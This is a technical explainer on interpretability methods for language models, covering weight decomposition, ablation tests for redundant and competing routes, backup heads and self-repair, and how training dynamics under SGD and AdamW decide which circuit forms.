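*Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, from the company Goodfire, leaves the trained model alone and splits its weights instead. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces plus a small remainder:

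$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top + \Delta$$

Each piece reads one direction, $v_c$, and writes one direction, $u_c$. The input weights of a single neuron are a special case, in which $u_c$ is nonzero only at that neuron. $u_c$ can also spread over many neurons, so one piece can represent a mechanism they share. In attention, a piece can likewise span several heads.

A second network predicts which pieces matter on each input. During training, the researchers remove the pieces it predicts don't matter, in whole or in part, searching for the combinations that do the most damage, and penalise the decomposition if the output changes. This is a stricter test than removing all of those pieces at once, as the example of two cancelling neurons shows. In the researchers' own comparisons on a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, the method gave a better trade-off between using few parts and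 reproducing the output than transcoders did.

In the "greater-than" task, GPT-2 small completes sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. The task shows how much the choice of unit can affect an explanation. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* compares two accounts of how the model does this. In the first, from 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien found MLP neurons that suppress years below the starting year and promote years above it. The point where suppression turns into promotion shifts with the starting year.

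For the second account, Goodfire trained cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to all later layers, and measured how each feature affects every possible answer. Some features also promote later years, but they depend much less on the starting year. One promotes 62 even when the war began in '90. Others work only in a narrow range, and one affects the answer only if the starting year is '11. Goodfire also found a feature that promotes even numbers after an odd starting year, one that promotes multiples of five, and one that promotes small numbers and so works against the task.

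The neurons seem to make a comparison that adjusts to the starting year, while the transcoder features look more like a collection of special cases. Part of the difference may come from how the neurons and features were selected. The 2023 study combined many prompts, whereas Goodfire used a single prompt with 1711, which makes a feature that works only for '11 much more likely to turn up. Goodfire also adds up everything a feature writes to later layers and ignores how features interact, which may explain why some features look different in ordinary text. Applying both methods to the same set of prompts would show how much of the difference comes from studying neurons or transcoder features.

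## How is competition between two routes measured in a trained model?

A trained model may have more than one route to an answer. In the key-value task, two upper heads might both fetch V12, so that either alone is enough. Two routes can also push towards different answers, for example if one head copies the latest value of K00 and another copies a stale one. Routes with unrelated functions can still interfere with each other if their outputs overlap in the residual stream, because a head that reads one signal then picks up part of the other. Ablating one component at a time doesn't distinguish these cases.

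### Blocking two routes, separately and together

The basic test compares four runs of the model: intact, with route A blocked, with route B blocked, and with both blocked. To block a route, the analyst cuts a link that the other route doesn't use, for example by path patching. Suppose the answer margins are as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | B intact | B blocked |
|---|---|---|
| **A intact** | 3.0 | 2.5 |
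| **A blocked** | 2.6 | 0.4 |

Blocking A costs 0.4 and blocking B costs 0.5, which suggests two minor routes. But blocking both costs 2.6. With $L$ for the loss of margin, the interaction is

$$I = L_{AB} - L_A - L_B = 2.6 - 0.4 - 0.5 = 1.7$$

An interaction this large relative to the losses from blocking each route alone shows that the routes are redundant. Blocking B reduces the margin by 0.5 when A is intact and by 2.2 when A is also blocked. The remaining 0.4 of the margin comes from outside both routes.

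If the interaction is zero, the two effects add up. If it is negative, either the model needs both routes at once or A and B are successive steps in one route, so ablating either one does nearly all the damage. Gong and colleagues use the same formula for pairs of heads, but apply it to all the logits instead of one margin and extend it to larger sets. Alex's model has 12 heads, which form 66 pairs, so testing every pair takes 79 runs per input, including the intact run and the 12 single ablations.

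Two routes can be redundant even if B writes the same vector whether or not A is blocked, because a saturated softmax later in the model can hide the loss of one of the two signals. To check whether B responds, the analyst can block A and freeze B's output at its value from the intact run. If the margin stays at 2.6, B didn't respond to the loss of A. If it falls to 1.5, B's response accounted for the 1.1 difference.

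The measured interaction also depends on the scale. Accuracy could miss the effect in the example, because the margin stays positive in all four runs. It can also show an interaction when there is none on the margin. In the one-layer model that Adhikari studied, neither head receives the other's output, so the interaction on any logit margin is exactly zero. But if two such heads each added 2 to a margin and the rest of the model subtracted 1, the answer would be wrong only with both heads removed, and the heads would look redundant if measured by accuracy.

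### Dividing the credit

Neither 0.4 nor 0.5 is a fair account of what A and B contribute to a joint effect of 2.6. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff, averages each route's effect over the two orders in which the analyst could block them:

$$\text{share}_A = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(3.0 - 2.6) + (2.5 - 0.4)\big] = 1.25$$
$$\text{share}_B = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(3.0 - 2.5) + (2.6 - 0.4)\big] = 1.35$$

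The shares always add up to the joint effect, but very different relations between the two routes can produce the same shares, as the first three rows below show. The intact margin is 3.0 in every row.

| Relation | A blocked | B blocked | Both blocked | Interaction | Shares of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is nearly enough | 2.6 | 2.5 | 0.4 | +1.7 | 1.25 and 1.35 |
| Effects add up | 1.75 | 1.65 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.25 and 1.35 |
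| Both are needed | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | −2.5 | 1.25 and 1.35 |
| B opposes the answer | −0.6 | 4.0 | 0.4 | 0 | 3.6 and −1.0 |

A share of 1.25 for A therefore means that the margin could fall by 0.4, 1.25 or 2.5 when A fails. Anyone who reports Shapley shares should also report the four margins.

### Backup heads and self-repair

The best-known case of redundancy is the "Mary and John" circuit in GPT-2 small, where backup heads can take over from the name movers. Researchers call this self-repair. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) summarises the earlier work. McGrath and colleagues (2023) saw layers compensate for one another in a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla and named this the Hydra effect. Rushing and Nanda (2024) traced part of self-repair to LayerNorm and part to a few late neurons that normally oppose the ablated head. They concluded that self-repair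 was noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation.

Gong and colleagues adapted the two-by-two test to search for backup heads. They removed a known set of heads and ranked every other head by how much the size of its ablation effect grew. In the example above, B's effect grows from 0.5 to 2.2. No score computed for one head at a time in the intact model can reliably find backups, because a completely dormant backup looks the same as an irrelevant head until other heads are removed.

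In GPT-2 small, removing the three name movers lowered the margin only from 2.57 to 2.29. Removing them together with the eight known backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. With the three name movers removed, the search ranked a known backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score from the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage reduced the figure to 40%, so the ranking depends on which heads are missing and not just on how badly the model is damaged.

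In the freezing test, with the name movers removed, holding the eight known backups at their original outputs lowered the margin by another 0.57. Holding the search's top eight instead lowered it by 0.90, and holding a random eight lowered it by 0.27, with wide variation. The method is less convincing beyond this circuit. Its ranking agreed with measured repair in eleven of twelve tests across four types of head, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

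Ahmad and colleagues argue that "backup" components do not switch on when another component fails, despite their name. They gave pairs of statements, one true and one false, to four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and asked for a verdict. In each model, one or two "core" neurons carried 53–57% of the preference for the right verdict. They moved a core neuron's activation in steps from its normal value (a dose of $\lambda = 1$) through the midpoint of the pair ($\lambda = 0$) to its value on the opposite statement ($\lambda = -1$). At each step they measured the contribution $E_r$ of a later unit $r$, such as a neuron.

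If the unit were an emergency backup, its contribution would stay flat until the core signal fell below some level, and then rise. Instead, most units followed a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

A unit with a negative slope $\gamma_r$ is a counterweight: it opposes the core's signal even in normal operation. Removing that signal takes $\lambda$ from 1 to 0, which raises the unit's contribution by $-\gamma_r$. An experimenter who compares the model only before and after an ablation will see this as repair. Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. On the "Mary and John" task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the line, and all seven were counterweights.

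The researchers selected units whose outputs visibly promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the 52 out of 68 isn't an estimate for the whole model. The lines fitted on three doses predicted the results at intermediate doses fairly well ($R^2$ of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model), but Ahmad and colleagues note that another smooth curve might have done so too. The main experiments cover only one task, at one token position.

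The two accounts are more similar than their terms suggest. The backups that Gong and colleagues studied were already active before the ablation, when together they added 0.57 to the margin directly. This rose to 1.68 after the ablation. Their response also grew gradually as the researchers removed more name movers, as a standing coupling would produce.

A third study, *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026), divides the repair by source. In GPT-2 XL, ablating the ten highest-ranked heads that retrieve the answer led to 0.97 logits of repair. Heads that normally suppress the answer contributed 0.32 of this by suppressing it less. Other heads and MLPs contributed 0.51, which leaves about 0.14 for the final normalisation. Weaker suppression by those heads is therefore only part of the explanation, though the 0.51 is a net figure for everything else in the model and may include other kinds of counterweights.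 The study also found repair in Pythia-410M after rounding the heads' weights to four bits, so repair doesn't occur only when outputs are set to zero.

### How strong is a block?

The dose scale also matters for the two-by-two test, because setting an activation to zero doesn't necessarily remove its signal. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5 on a true statement and 3 on its false partner. The midpoint, 4, carries no information about truth, and one unit of dose is a change of 1 in activation. An activation of zero is therefore a dose of −4, while the false statement's own value is a dose of −1. Setting the neuron to zero on the true statement inserts a "false" signal four times as strong as normal, and on the false statement it strengthens the correct signal to the same level.

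Ahmad and colleagues point out that replacing an activation with its dataset average is neutral only on average, and that it can still cause a large change for pairs of inputs with only a small difference between them. If the intervention inverts a signal in one cell of the two-by-two table but only removes it in another, the interaction partly measures that mismatch. When a route carries a contrast between two inputs, replacing the activation with the midpoint of the pair blocks the route more cleanly.

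### Components that oppose the answer

*Copy Suppression* describes a head in GPT-2 small that lowers the logit of the token the model is currently predicting. This can make the prediction better or worse. In the "Mary and John" task, the negative name movers lower the logit of Mary, the correct answer. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examines heads that lower John's logit instead, in models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. In each model, the researchers replaced the output of one head at a time with its average and chose the head whose removal most weakened the preference for the correct name. From the last position, the chosen heads gave 93%, 34% and 53% of their attention, respectively, to the second "John", and their direct outputs lowered its logit.

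Opposition can also occur within a single circuit. In the 18-neuron circuit for verb agreement from *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, five of the eight neurons after the attention head oppose the correct verb.

A suppressing head can look like a backup if the analyst calculates only the interaction. Suppose route A adds 3.2 to the margin, a suppressing head S cancels a quarter of that, and the rest of the model adds 0.6:

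| | S intact | S blocked |
|---|---|---|
| **A intact** | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| **A blocked** | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Blocking A causes a loss of 2.4, blocking S causes a gain of 0.8, and blocking both causes a loss of 2.4. The interaction is 2.4 − 2.4 + 0.8 = +0.8, positive as it was for the redundant routes. But S suppresses A's contribution and never supports the answer, so blocking S has no effect once A is blocked. The sign of the effect of blocking S alone distinguishes it from a redundant route. So does the score that Gong and colleagues use, because S's ablation effect shrinks instead of growing after A is removed.

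### Recalled facts against facts in the prompt

Routes compete by promoting different answers when a prompt contradicts what a model learned in training. Given "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The Eiffel Tower is in", the model can copy "Rome" from the prompt or recall "Paris". The useful margin is the model's score for "Rome" minus its score for "Paris".

The intact margin doesn't show how strong each route is. A lead of 1.0 for Rome could come from a copying route worth 3.5 and a recall route worth −2.5, or from routes worth 1.2 and −0.2. If a better-known fact made recall 50% stronger, the answer would change to Paris in the first case, with a margin of −0.25, but would stay Rome in the second, with a margin of 0.9.

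A model seems less likely to follow the prompt over a conflicting fact when it knows that fact well. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) tested five models in settings that explicitly involve both the prompt and the recalled fact. Each one-unit increase in the fact's log-popularity lowered the odds of following the prompt by 31–40%. A Llama model followed the prompt 85% of the time for the least certain facts and 54% of the time for the most certain. These results are behavioural, so they don't identify which heads cause the shift.

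Earlier studies proposed that "memory heads" promote the recalled answer and "context heads" promote the one in the prompt. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) casts doubt on those labels. It reproduced the finding that strengthening or weakening certain heads changes how often the model gives the factual answer, but the same heads also suppressed the true answer when the prompt stated it. They seem to suppress copied tokens in general, not only false ones. An experiment that uses only false statements can't detect this, because the copied token is always false.

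A head's role may also change between prompts. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes 2025 work by the group behind the ParaConflict benchmark, in which context heads and memory heads could switch roles after a slight change in the degree of conflict. In that work, the effect of intervening on several heads together was also not necessarily the sum of their separate effects. The blocking test should therefore run separately on each type of prompt, because a head that adds 1 to the margin on half the prompts and subtracts 1 on the rest has an average effect of zero.

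### Interference through shared directions

Suppose the lower head in the key-value route tags each value with its key, and another component marks recent writes. The recency mark has a strength of 3, and its direction has a cosine of 0.2 with that of the K00 tag. When the upper head's query is for K00, the recency mark therefore acts as a false K00 tag of strength 0.6 on every recent write, whichever key the write belongs to.

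Blocking the whole component would remove the false tags, but also the information about which write is the latest. A narrower intervention removes only the part of the mark along the K00 direction, leaving 98% of the mark's length. If the upper head then separates V12 from the values of other keys more clearly, and still attends more to recent writes, the overlap was causing interference. The margin alone may not show this, because effects that are purely additive in the upper head's score can produce an interaction of either sign, or none, after the softmax.

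Researchers can use the weights to choose which units to examine. For each of their 81 units, Ahmad and colleagues measured how closely the direction the core neuron writes matches the directions the unit reads. Units with a closer match tended to respond more strongly, with a rank correlation of 0.73 over all units and 0.55 to 0.82 within individual models. The match doesn't predict the sign or exact size of the response, so it doesn't show whether the response is interference or useful communication.

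Every route also shares LayerNorm's divisor, so routes can interact even when they write in perpendicular directions. When Gong and colleagues tested for this by freezing the divisor at its original value, their search found the known backups slightly more reliably (98% instead of 94%), so normalisation had been obscuring the pattern rather than producing it.

### Which head does a neuron work through?

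If two heads could both carry a signal, an analyst may want to know which of them a given neuron uses. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* defines routed sufficiency for this purpose. The analyst first measures the sufficiency of neuron $n$ by patching in its activation from the source input, and then repeats the patch with what head $h$ receives from the neuron's position held at its base value:

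$$\text{RSuff}_{n \to h} = \text{Suff}(n) - \text{Suff}(n;\, h \text{ blocked})$$

The difference is the part of the neuron's effect that vanishes with the head blocked. For a neuron that comes after the head, the analyst patches the head and restores the neuron:

$$\text{RSuff}_{h \to n} = \text{Suff}(h) - \text{Suff}(h;\, n \text{ restored})$$

A neuron before the heads counts as being on either route only if blocking both heads together removes at least 5% of its sufficiency. Its share for each head is then that head's routed sufficiency divided by the total for the two, with negative values set to zero. Here are five invented neurons, each with a sufficiency of 10%:

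| Neuron | Head 1 blocked | Head 2 blocked | Both blocked | Routed through head 1 | Routed through head 2 | Assignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2% | 10% | 2% | 8% | 0% | Head 1 |
| Q | 10% | 3% | 3% | 0% | 7% | Head 2 |
| R | 6% | 6% | 2% | 4% | 4% | Both |
| S | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0% | 0% | Neither |
| T | 10% | 10% | 1% | 0% | 0% | Undefined |

The share formula fails for neuron T. Its signal can travel through either head, so blocking one changes nothing, while blocking both removes nearly everything. The neuron passes the 5% threshold, but its shares are undefined because the formula divides zero by zero. If noise alone produced single-head effects of 0.3% and 0.1%, the formula would assign 75% to head 1. The shares therefore need to be reported with the effect of blocking both heads, just as Shapley values need to be reported with the four margins.

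The "neither" category would also include a neuron that changes where the head attends, because the block covers only what the head carries through its values. Setting negative values to zero hides any head through which the neuron works against its own main effect. These cases matter less here because the study used the thresholds and shares only to colour a diagram.

### A common frame for candidate routes

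When there are more than two candidate routes, the analyst first has to decide which pairs are worth blocking. In Alex's toolkit, a one-person project that has not been peer reviewed, the command "route-competition-report" ranks candidates under identical conditions. The *Analysis CLI Guide* gives an example, without results, that compares query routes into heads L2H1, L1H2 and L0H0. Each route gets four dimensions, measured at the queried key, just before its head reads the stream. All three routes use the same pairs of inputs (between 16 and 64 of each type), the same data splits and the same two checkpoints.

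Each condition removes an unfair advantage. Even a random subspace captures more of the stream at a higher rank, so a candidate with more dimensions could win by size alone. A candidate could also win without being the better route if it were tested on easier reads or scored on a different scalar, such as the correct logit instead of the margin.

The frame still biases the ranking towards some routes. The lower head in the proposed key-value solution acts at the value positions, so it would score badly at the queried key even if the whole behaviour depended on it. A ranking also doesn't show whether the top two candidates compete, substitute for each other or act in sequence. The analyst needs the blocking test to distinguish these cases.

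To compare models across training seeds, the toolkit keeps three heads from each model: a winner, a runner-up and a bottom control. The bottom control shows what a head scores when it has no apparent part in the matching, and the runner-up shows whether the winner is exceptional or just slightly ahead. The toolkit ranks heads by how well their attention scores separate support from distractors, so the winner is the best matcher but not necessarily the head that matters most for the answer. Picking the best of twelve heads also tends to overstate the winner's lead on the reads used to pick it, so its score should come from fresh reads.

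### How much of the margin do the routes explain?

A high-ranking route may still account for little of the model's improvement. The toolkit's closure test asks how well changes in the routes predict changes in the answer margin. For each interval $t$ between checkpoints, it fits a weighted sum, in outline

$$\Delta m_t = \beta_0 + \sum_r \beta_r\, \Delta r_t + \varepsilon_t$$

where $\Delta r_t$ is the change in route $r$ and $\varepsilon_t$ is what the routes leave unexplained. The command "route-family-closure-report" repeats the fit on the same data with different families of routes. The example in the *Analysis CLI Guide* has six QK routes, six routes into the heads' OV matrices, four OV outputs, and a combined family of all sixteen.

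Suppose QK routes alone explain 60% of the variation in $\Delta m$, OV routes alone explain 55%, and both together explain 70%. OV routes then add 10 percentage points to what QK routes explain, and QK routes add 15 to what OV routes explain. Either family could account for the other 45 points. Training may have improved matching and copying at the same time, so this overlap doesn't show that one could replace the other.

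On the data used for fitting, a larger family of routes always does at least as well as a smaller one. If each of the example's 50 training steps gives one observation, sixteen routes made of random numbers would explain about 33% of the variation on average, and six would explain about 12%. A fair comparison therefore requires fitting the weights on some steps and measuring the error on others.

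The weights of individual routes are less reliable still, because routes that change together are almost interchangeable in the fit. Take two routes and two intervals. In one interval both routes change by 1.0 and the margin rises by 2.0. In the other, route X changes by 2.0 and route Y by 2.1. The fitted weights then depend on tiny differences in the margin:

| Rise in margin in the other interval | Weight of X | Weight of Y |
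|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 2 | 0 |
| 4.1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4.2 | 0 | 2 |

A measurement error of 0.1 can move all the credit from one route to the other. More data helps only slowly when the routes are highly correlated, because a correlation of 0.99 makes the standard errors of their weights about seven times as large as they would be for uncorrelated routes.

The families in the guide's example make such correlations likely. Judging by their names, they mix small parts of the stream, such as the four query dimensions of L2H1, with routes covering the whole stream at the same layer and position. Each small part lies inside the whole stream, so the two will tend to change together. A good fit for the QK family might then come entirely from the whole-stream route and give little evidence about the heads. Fitting the head routes without the whole-stream ones would show how much the heads explain. Blocking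 those heads at a single checkpoint would test whether the answer depends on them.

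## Why does one route win or replace another during training?

Blocking a route in a trained model shows how much the model relies on it, but not why training produced that route when another would have worked. Training changes the weights in many small steps, so an analyst can estimate how much each step strengthened or weakened a route.

### How one training step changes a route

Let $\theta$ stand for all the model's weights and $S(\theta)$ for the score of a route, such as how well a head separates support from distractors on a fixed set of reads. If a training step changes the weights by $\Delta\theta$, the score changes by approximately

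$$\Delta S \approx \nabla S \cdot \Delta\theta$$

This is a first-order estimate, so it treats the score as changing linearly over the step. The dot product is a sum over individual weights, so the analyst can split it by component, such as a head's query matrix or the first MLP.

Plain gradient descent moves the weights against the gradient of the loss $L$, at a learning rate $\eta$:

$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\,\nabla L \quad\Rightarrow\quad \Delta S \approx -\eta\,\nabla S \cdot \nabla L$$

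A route grows when moving the weights in the direction that raises its score would also lower the loss. This growth doesn't prove that the route itself is useful, because a step that improves a second route can also raise the first route's score if the two share weights.

In an invented example with two weights, $a$ is how strongly a head matches keys and $b$ is how strongly it copies values. The route's score is their product, $S = ab$, because matching is useless without copying. At $a = 2$ and $b = 1$, the score is 2 and its gradient is $(b, a) = (1, 2)$. Suppose the gradient of the loss on the current batch is $(-0.3, 0.1)$. Raising $a$ would lower the loss, but raising $b$ would increase it slightly, perhaps because stronger copying disturbs some other prediction.

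With a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent raises $a$ by 0.03 and lowers $b$ by 0.01. The predicted change in the score is $1 \times 0.03 - 2 \times 0.01 = +0.01$. The actual change is $2.03 \times 0.99 - 2 = +0.0097$, so the route grows by nearly the predicted amount.

### What Adam changes

Most language models don't train with plain gradient descent. Alex's reference model, part of a one-person project without peer review, uses AdamW, a common version of the Adam optimiser. For each weight, AdamW keeps a running average $p$ of past gradients (the momentum) and a running average $q$ of their squares. With $g_t$ for the current gradient, and leaving out a tiny constant and a correction for the first few steps,

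$$p_t = \beta_1 p_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t, \qquad q_t = \beta_2 q_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2$$

$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\left(\frac{p_t}{\sqrt{q_t}} + \lambda\theta\right)$$

The last term, weight decay, pulls every weight towards zero. According to *Reproducibility*, Alex sets $\beta_1$ to 0.9, $\beta_2$ to 0.95 and $\lambda$ to 0.01.

Dividing by $\sqrt{q_t}$ removes most of the difference in size between gradients. If both gradients in the example have been constant for many steps, the ratio $p_t/\sqrt{q_t}$ is −1 for $a$ and +1 for $b$. Both weights then move by the full learning rate, even though one gradient is three times as large as the other. Momentum makes each update depend on earlier gradients too. If the gradient for $b$ was −0.1 until the current batch, where it is +0.1, its running average is $0.9 \times (-0.1) + 0.1 \times 0.1 = -0.08$, so $b$ keeps rising.

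| Update (without weight decay) | Change in $a$ | Change in $b$ | Predicted change in score | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | +0.03 | −0.01 | +0.010 | +0.0097 |
| Adam, both gradients constant | +0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.11 |
| Adam, gradient for $b$ has just changed sign | +0.10 | +0.08 | +0.26 | +0.268 |

The current gradient is the same in all three rows, but the route grows in two and shrinks in the other. In the last row, the current gradient contributes −0.01 to the predicted change and momentum contributes +0.27. The route therefore grows because of earlier batches, even though the current batch alone would slightly weaken it.

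The *Analysis CLI Guide* documents a command that makes this split for the rank-8 matching score of head L2H1. The command reports the contributions of the current gradient, momentum and weight decay, as well as the change plain gradient descent would have made with and without clipping (Alex's training run shortens any gradient longer than 1.0). A second command does the same for a head's output, and shows how much of the change came from the head's query, key, value and output matrices. The guide gives no results for either command.

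The split requires the exact values of $p$ and $q$ at each step. Comparing two saved copies of the weights gives the total update between them, but not how much of it came from momentum, so the analyst has to save the optimiser's state during training or replay the run with the same batches in the same order. Alex's tools stop with an error if the learning rate or the size of the recomputed gradient doesn't match the recorded run.

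The optimiser can determine whether a model finds a general solution. A forum post, *what transformers learn when they solve majority*, compares optimisers on a majority task. With a one-dimensional embedding, models trained with Adam on sequences of length 11 were 100% accurate at length 301 in all ten seeds, while models trained with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) stayed at chance. Widening the embedding to 1,024 dimensions brought SGD to about 95%, but its models still didn't generalise. AdamW matched Adam in small models, but six of its ten seeds failed at 1,024 dimensions. These experiments test whether training succeeds, not which of two working routes a model learns. Alex has set up a closer comparison that trains the key-value model with different optimisers from the same seed, but *Reproducibility* describes it only as a bounded control and gives no outcome.

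### Checking the estimate

The first-order estimate gets worse as the weights move further. Suppose that over 250 steps $a$ rises steadily from 2 to 3 and $b$ from 1 to 2. The gradient at the start predicts that the score $ab$ will rise by $1 \times 1 + 2 \times 1 = 3$, but it rises by 4, from 2 to 6. Recomputing the gradient at each step and adding up the 250 predictions gives 3.996. Comparing the predicted change with the actual change shows whether the checkpoints are close enough together for the attribution to be meaningful. If the prediction misses a quarter of the growth, the split between components may be wrong by at least as much.

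Even a close match accounts only for growth that has already happened, because the analyst needs $\Delta\theta$ to calculate it. An explanation of why one route wins should also let the analyst predict which route will win.

### A forecast that failed

Alex attempted such a forecast in the draft of April 2026. The candidates were family 7 and family 4, the two feature pairs from the neuron-group ablation. Alex first used the first-order measure to estimate how much three components had changed each family's score:

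| Component | Family 7 | Family 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Head L0H3 | −0.032 | −0.059 |
| First MLP | +0.115 | +0.077 |
| Four neurons in the third MLP | +0.028 | +0.129 |
| **Total** | **+0.110** | **+0.147** |

Updates to L0H3 lowered both scores even though, in Alex's reading, they helped reduce the loss. The first MLP did most to build family 7, and the four later neurons did most to build family 4.

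The forecast used only data from before step 2,000, when neither family had become useful by Alex's criterion. It combined seven factors, including how much training had pushed each score, how well the updates lined up with the score's gradient, how much the updates reduced the loss, and how active the features already were. Family 4 received 4 points and family 7 received none, so family 4 was forecast to become useful first. Instead, family 7 became useful at step 2,250 and family 4 at step 2,500. Family 7 was also associated with a much larger gain on held-out key-value pairs (0.196 against 0.022).

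With two candidates, a coin toss would be right half the time, and the two dates are only one checkpoint apart. The failure is therefore weak evidence about which of the seven factors was at fault. Alex suspects that the factors lacked a measure of generalisation and that summing the features in each family hid their separate roles. The competition may also have been weak, since the two scores had a correlation of 0.77 and moved in opposite directions in only 24% of intervals. A more basic problem is that a growing feature score need not matter for the answer, as the neuron-group ablation on the same model showed.

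Alex proposes that, in general, route $P$ wins over route $Q$ if $-\nabla S_P \cdot \nabla L$ is larger than $-\nabla S_Q \cdot \nabla L$ when averaged over the data. The draft labels this a research target, not a result. The rule as stated describes plain gradient descent, so it would need terms for scaling, momentum and weight decay to apply to a model trained with AdamW.

### How one route can slow another

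The rule also has to account for how the gradients change as the routes grow. Once one route solves an example, that example contributes almost nothing to the loss gradient, so it no longer helps build a second route.

*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) explains why one route wins or replaces another in a two-layer attention-only model with one head per layer. The model sees pairs of tokens, such as "ab, gh, ab, g", and must complete the last pair, here with "h". It can use an induction circuit to find the partner of "g" earlier in the sequence, or it can memorise during training that "g" usually goes with "h" and predict "h" directly from the current token.

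The researchers prove that, under simplifying assumptions, gradient descent keeps the model within a small set of possible weights if it starts there. For this model, 28 numbers describe the set, and each gives the strength of one interpretable operation, such as "attend to the previous position". Only four of them changed much during training. Three make up the induction circuit. They control the first head's attention to the previous token, the second head's matching, and how strongly the output layer reads what the second head retrieved. The fourth gives the strength of the memorised link from a token to its usual partner. When the researchers trained only these four numbers, the model learned in much the same way as it did without the restriction.

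The memorised link formed first because it is a single change that helps immediately, whereas the three parts of the induction circuit depend on one another. Such dependence slows early learning, as in the two-weight example. If $a$ and $b$ both start at 0.1, the gradient of $ab$ with respect to each weight is only 0.1, so each changes slowly until the other has grown.

Once the memorised link is strong, the gradient for the induction circuit shrinks to a fraction

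$$f_r + (1 - f_r)\,f_v$$

of its former size. Here $f_r$ is the share of queries with rare tokens, which the model never sees often enough to memorise, and $f_v$ is the share of the remaining queries in which the partner differs from the usual one. If both are 10%, the fraction is $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.19$, so the induction circuit receives less than a fifth of the gradient it would otherwise get. Repetition helps it. If the relevant pair appears $b$ times in a long context instead of once, the gradient is about $b$ times as large.

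The formula is exact only in the limit of a very strong memorised link and a large vocabulary. The proof also fixes what the heads copy and assumes that all token and position embeddings are perpendicular to one another. Musat and colleagues don't prove that a model starting outside the small set will move towards it, though this happens in their experiments.

### A larger effect on the loss did not pick the winner

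If the first route to grow can hold back the others, the route that would reduce the loss most may never form. *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions* (Vakalis, 2026) tested this on world models, which learn an internal state of an environment from a stream of observations. The environment had a hidden parameter that the model could either read directly from a single frame or infer from how the system responded over time to known inputs.

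For each route, Vakalis measured how much the training loss would rise if a simple predictor replaced the route's information. The increase was larger for the frame route in one setting and for the temporal route in the other. Before training, Vakalis registered the prediction that the model would use the route with the larger increase in each setting.

The prediction failed. The model used the frame route in both settings, in every training run and at every scheduled evaluation. In the setting that favoured the temporal route, the outcome was about 51 standard errors from the prediction. The temporal route was available to the model. When Vakalis removed the frame route during training, a linear probe could recover the parameter through the temporal route with an $R^2$ of 0.90 (1 would be perfect).

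This is compatible with the first-order measure, because removing a whole route compares two distant points, while each training step depends on the gradient at the current weights. The frame route might have grown faster at the start and then reduced the gradient for the temporal route, as the memorised link did for the induction circuit. Vakalis lists this kind of gradient starvation among several possible causes, along with the alignment of the starting weights, but doesn't test them.

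A second type of model, trained on sequences recorded from the first, showed the same pattern across four settings. The probe's $R^2$ for the parameter was 0.91 to 0.98 from frames and slightly below zero from the temporal route. This is weaker evidence because the temporal route never passed the threshold in this model without direct supervision, so it wasn't shown to be a real competitor. It did still improve the model's predictions by about 0.015 nats per token.

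Chance also plays a part. Vakalis trained 20 models with the same architecture, data and schedule, near the point where the temporal route starts to become readable. The route had passed the probe's threshold in none of them after 4,000 steps and in nine after 16,000. Nobody could have predicted which nine from the architecture, data and schedule alone.

In a separate, exploratory experiment, models failed to learn a route even though no other route competed with it. Using a statistic of past observations would have lowered the prediction loss by only about 0.3%, and none of five models learned to compute it. When Vakalis added the statistic itself as a training target, a model of the same size learned it with the same data and number of steps. With one of two seeds, the model memorised the training episodes instead, until Vakalis gave the new target ten times as much weight. A route can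 therefore fail to form simply because it would reduce the loss too little.

### Three possible induction circuits

Runs may learn different circuits because they start from different weights. Musat and colleagues tested this in a model with three layers and one head per layer. The previous-token head and the matching head can be in any two of the three layers, so there are three possible circuits. They varied the starting strengths of two links and recorded which circuit the model learned. The strength of the 1→2 link is how strongly the layer-2 head matches against what layer 1 wrote, and the strength of the 2→3 link is how strongly the layer-3 head matches against what layer 2 wrote.

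| Previous-token head | Matching head | Starting strengths that favour the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Strong 1→2 link and strong 2→3 link |
| Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Stronger 1→2 link |
| Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Strong 2→3 link |

Starting with the strongest parts can explain why a circuit wins in the last row, but the first circuit also benefits from a link it doesn't use, and the second benefits only from such a link.

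Musat and colleagues attribute this to what the circuits share. The first two circuits both need layer 1 to attend to the previous token, so progress on one helps the other. The third needs layer 2 to attend to the previous token, which conflicts with layer 2's matching role in the first circuit. It also needs layer 3 to match against layer 2's output, whereas the second circuit needs layer 3 to match against layer 1's. A strong 2→3 link may therefore help the first circuit indirectly by strengthening the third, which suppresses the second and makes it easier for the first to develop.

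The boundaries between outcomes fit this account. A tiny change in the starting strengths can switch the model between the third circuit and either of the others, while the change from the first to the second is gradual. The researchers also followed 12 seeds through training and think these runs support the explanation. Blocking one circuit during training to see whether its rival grows would be a more direct test, but they didn't do this. The number of possible pairs grows quickly with the number of heads per layer, so predicting the winner from the starting weights would be harder in an ordinary model.

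### Six runs of a lookup task

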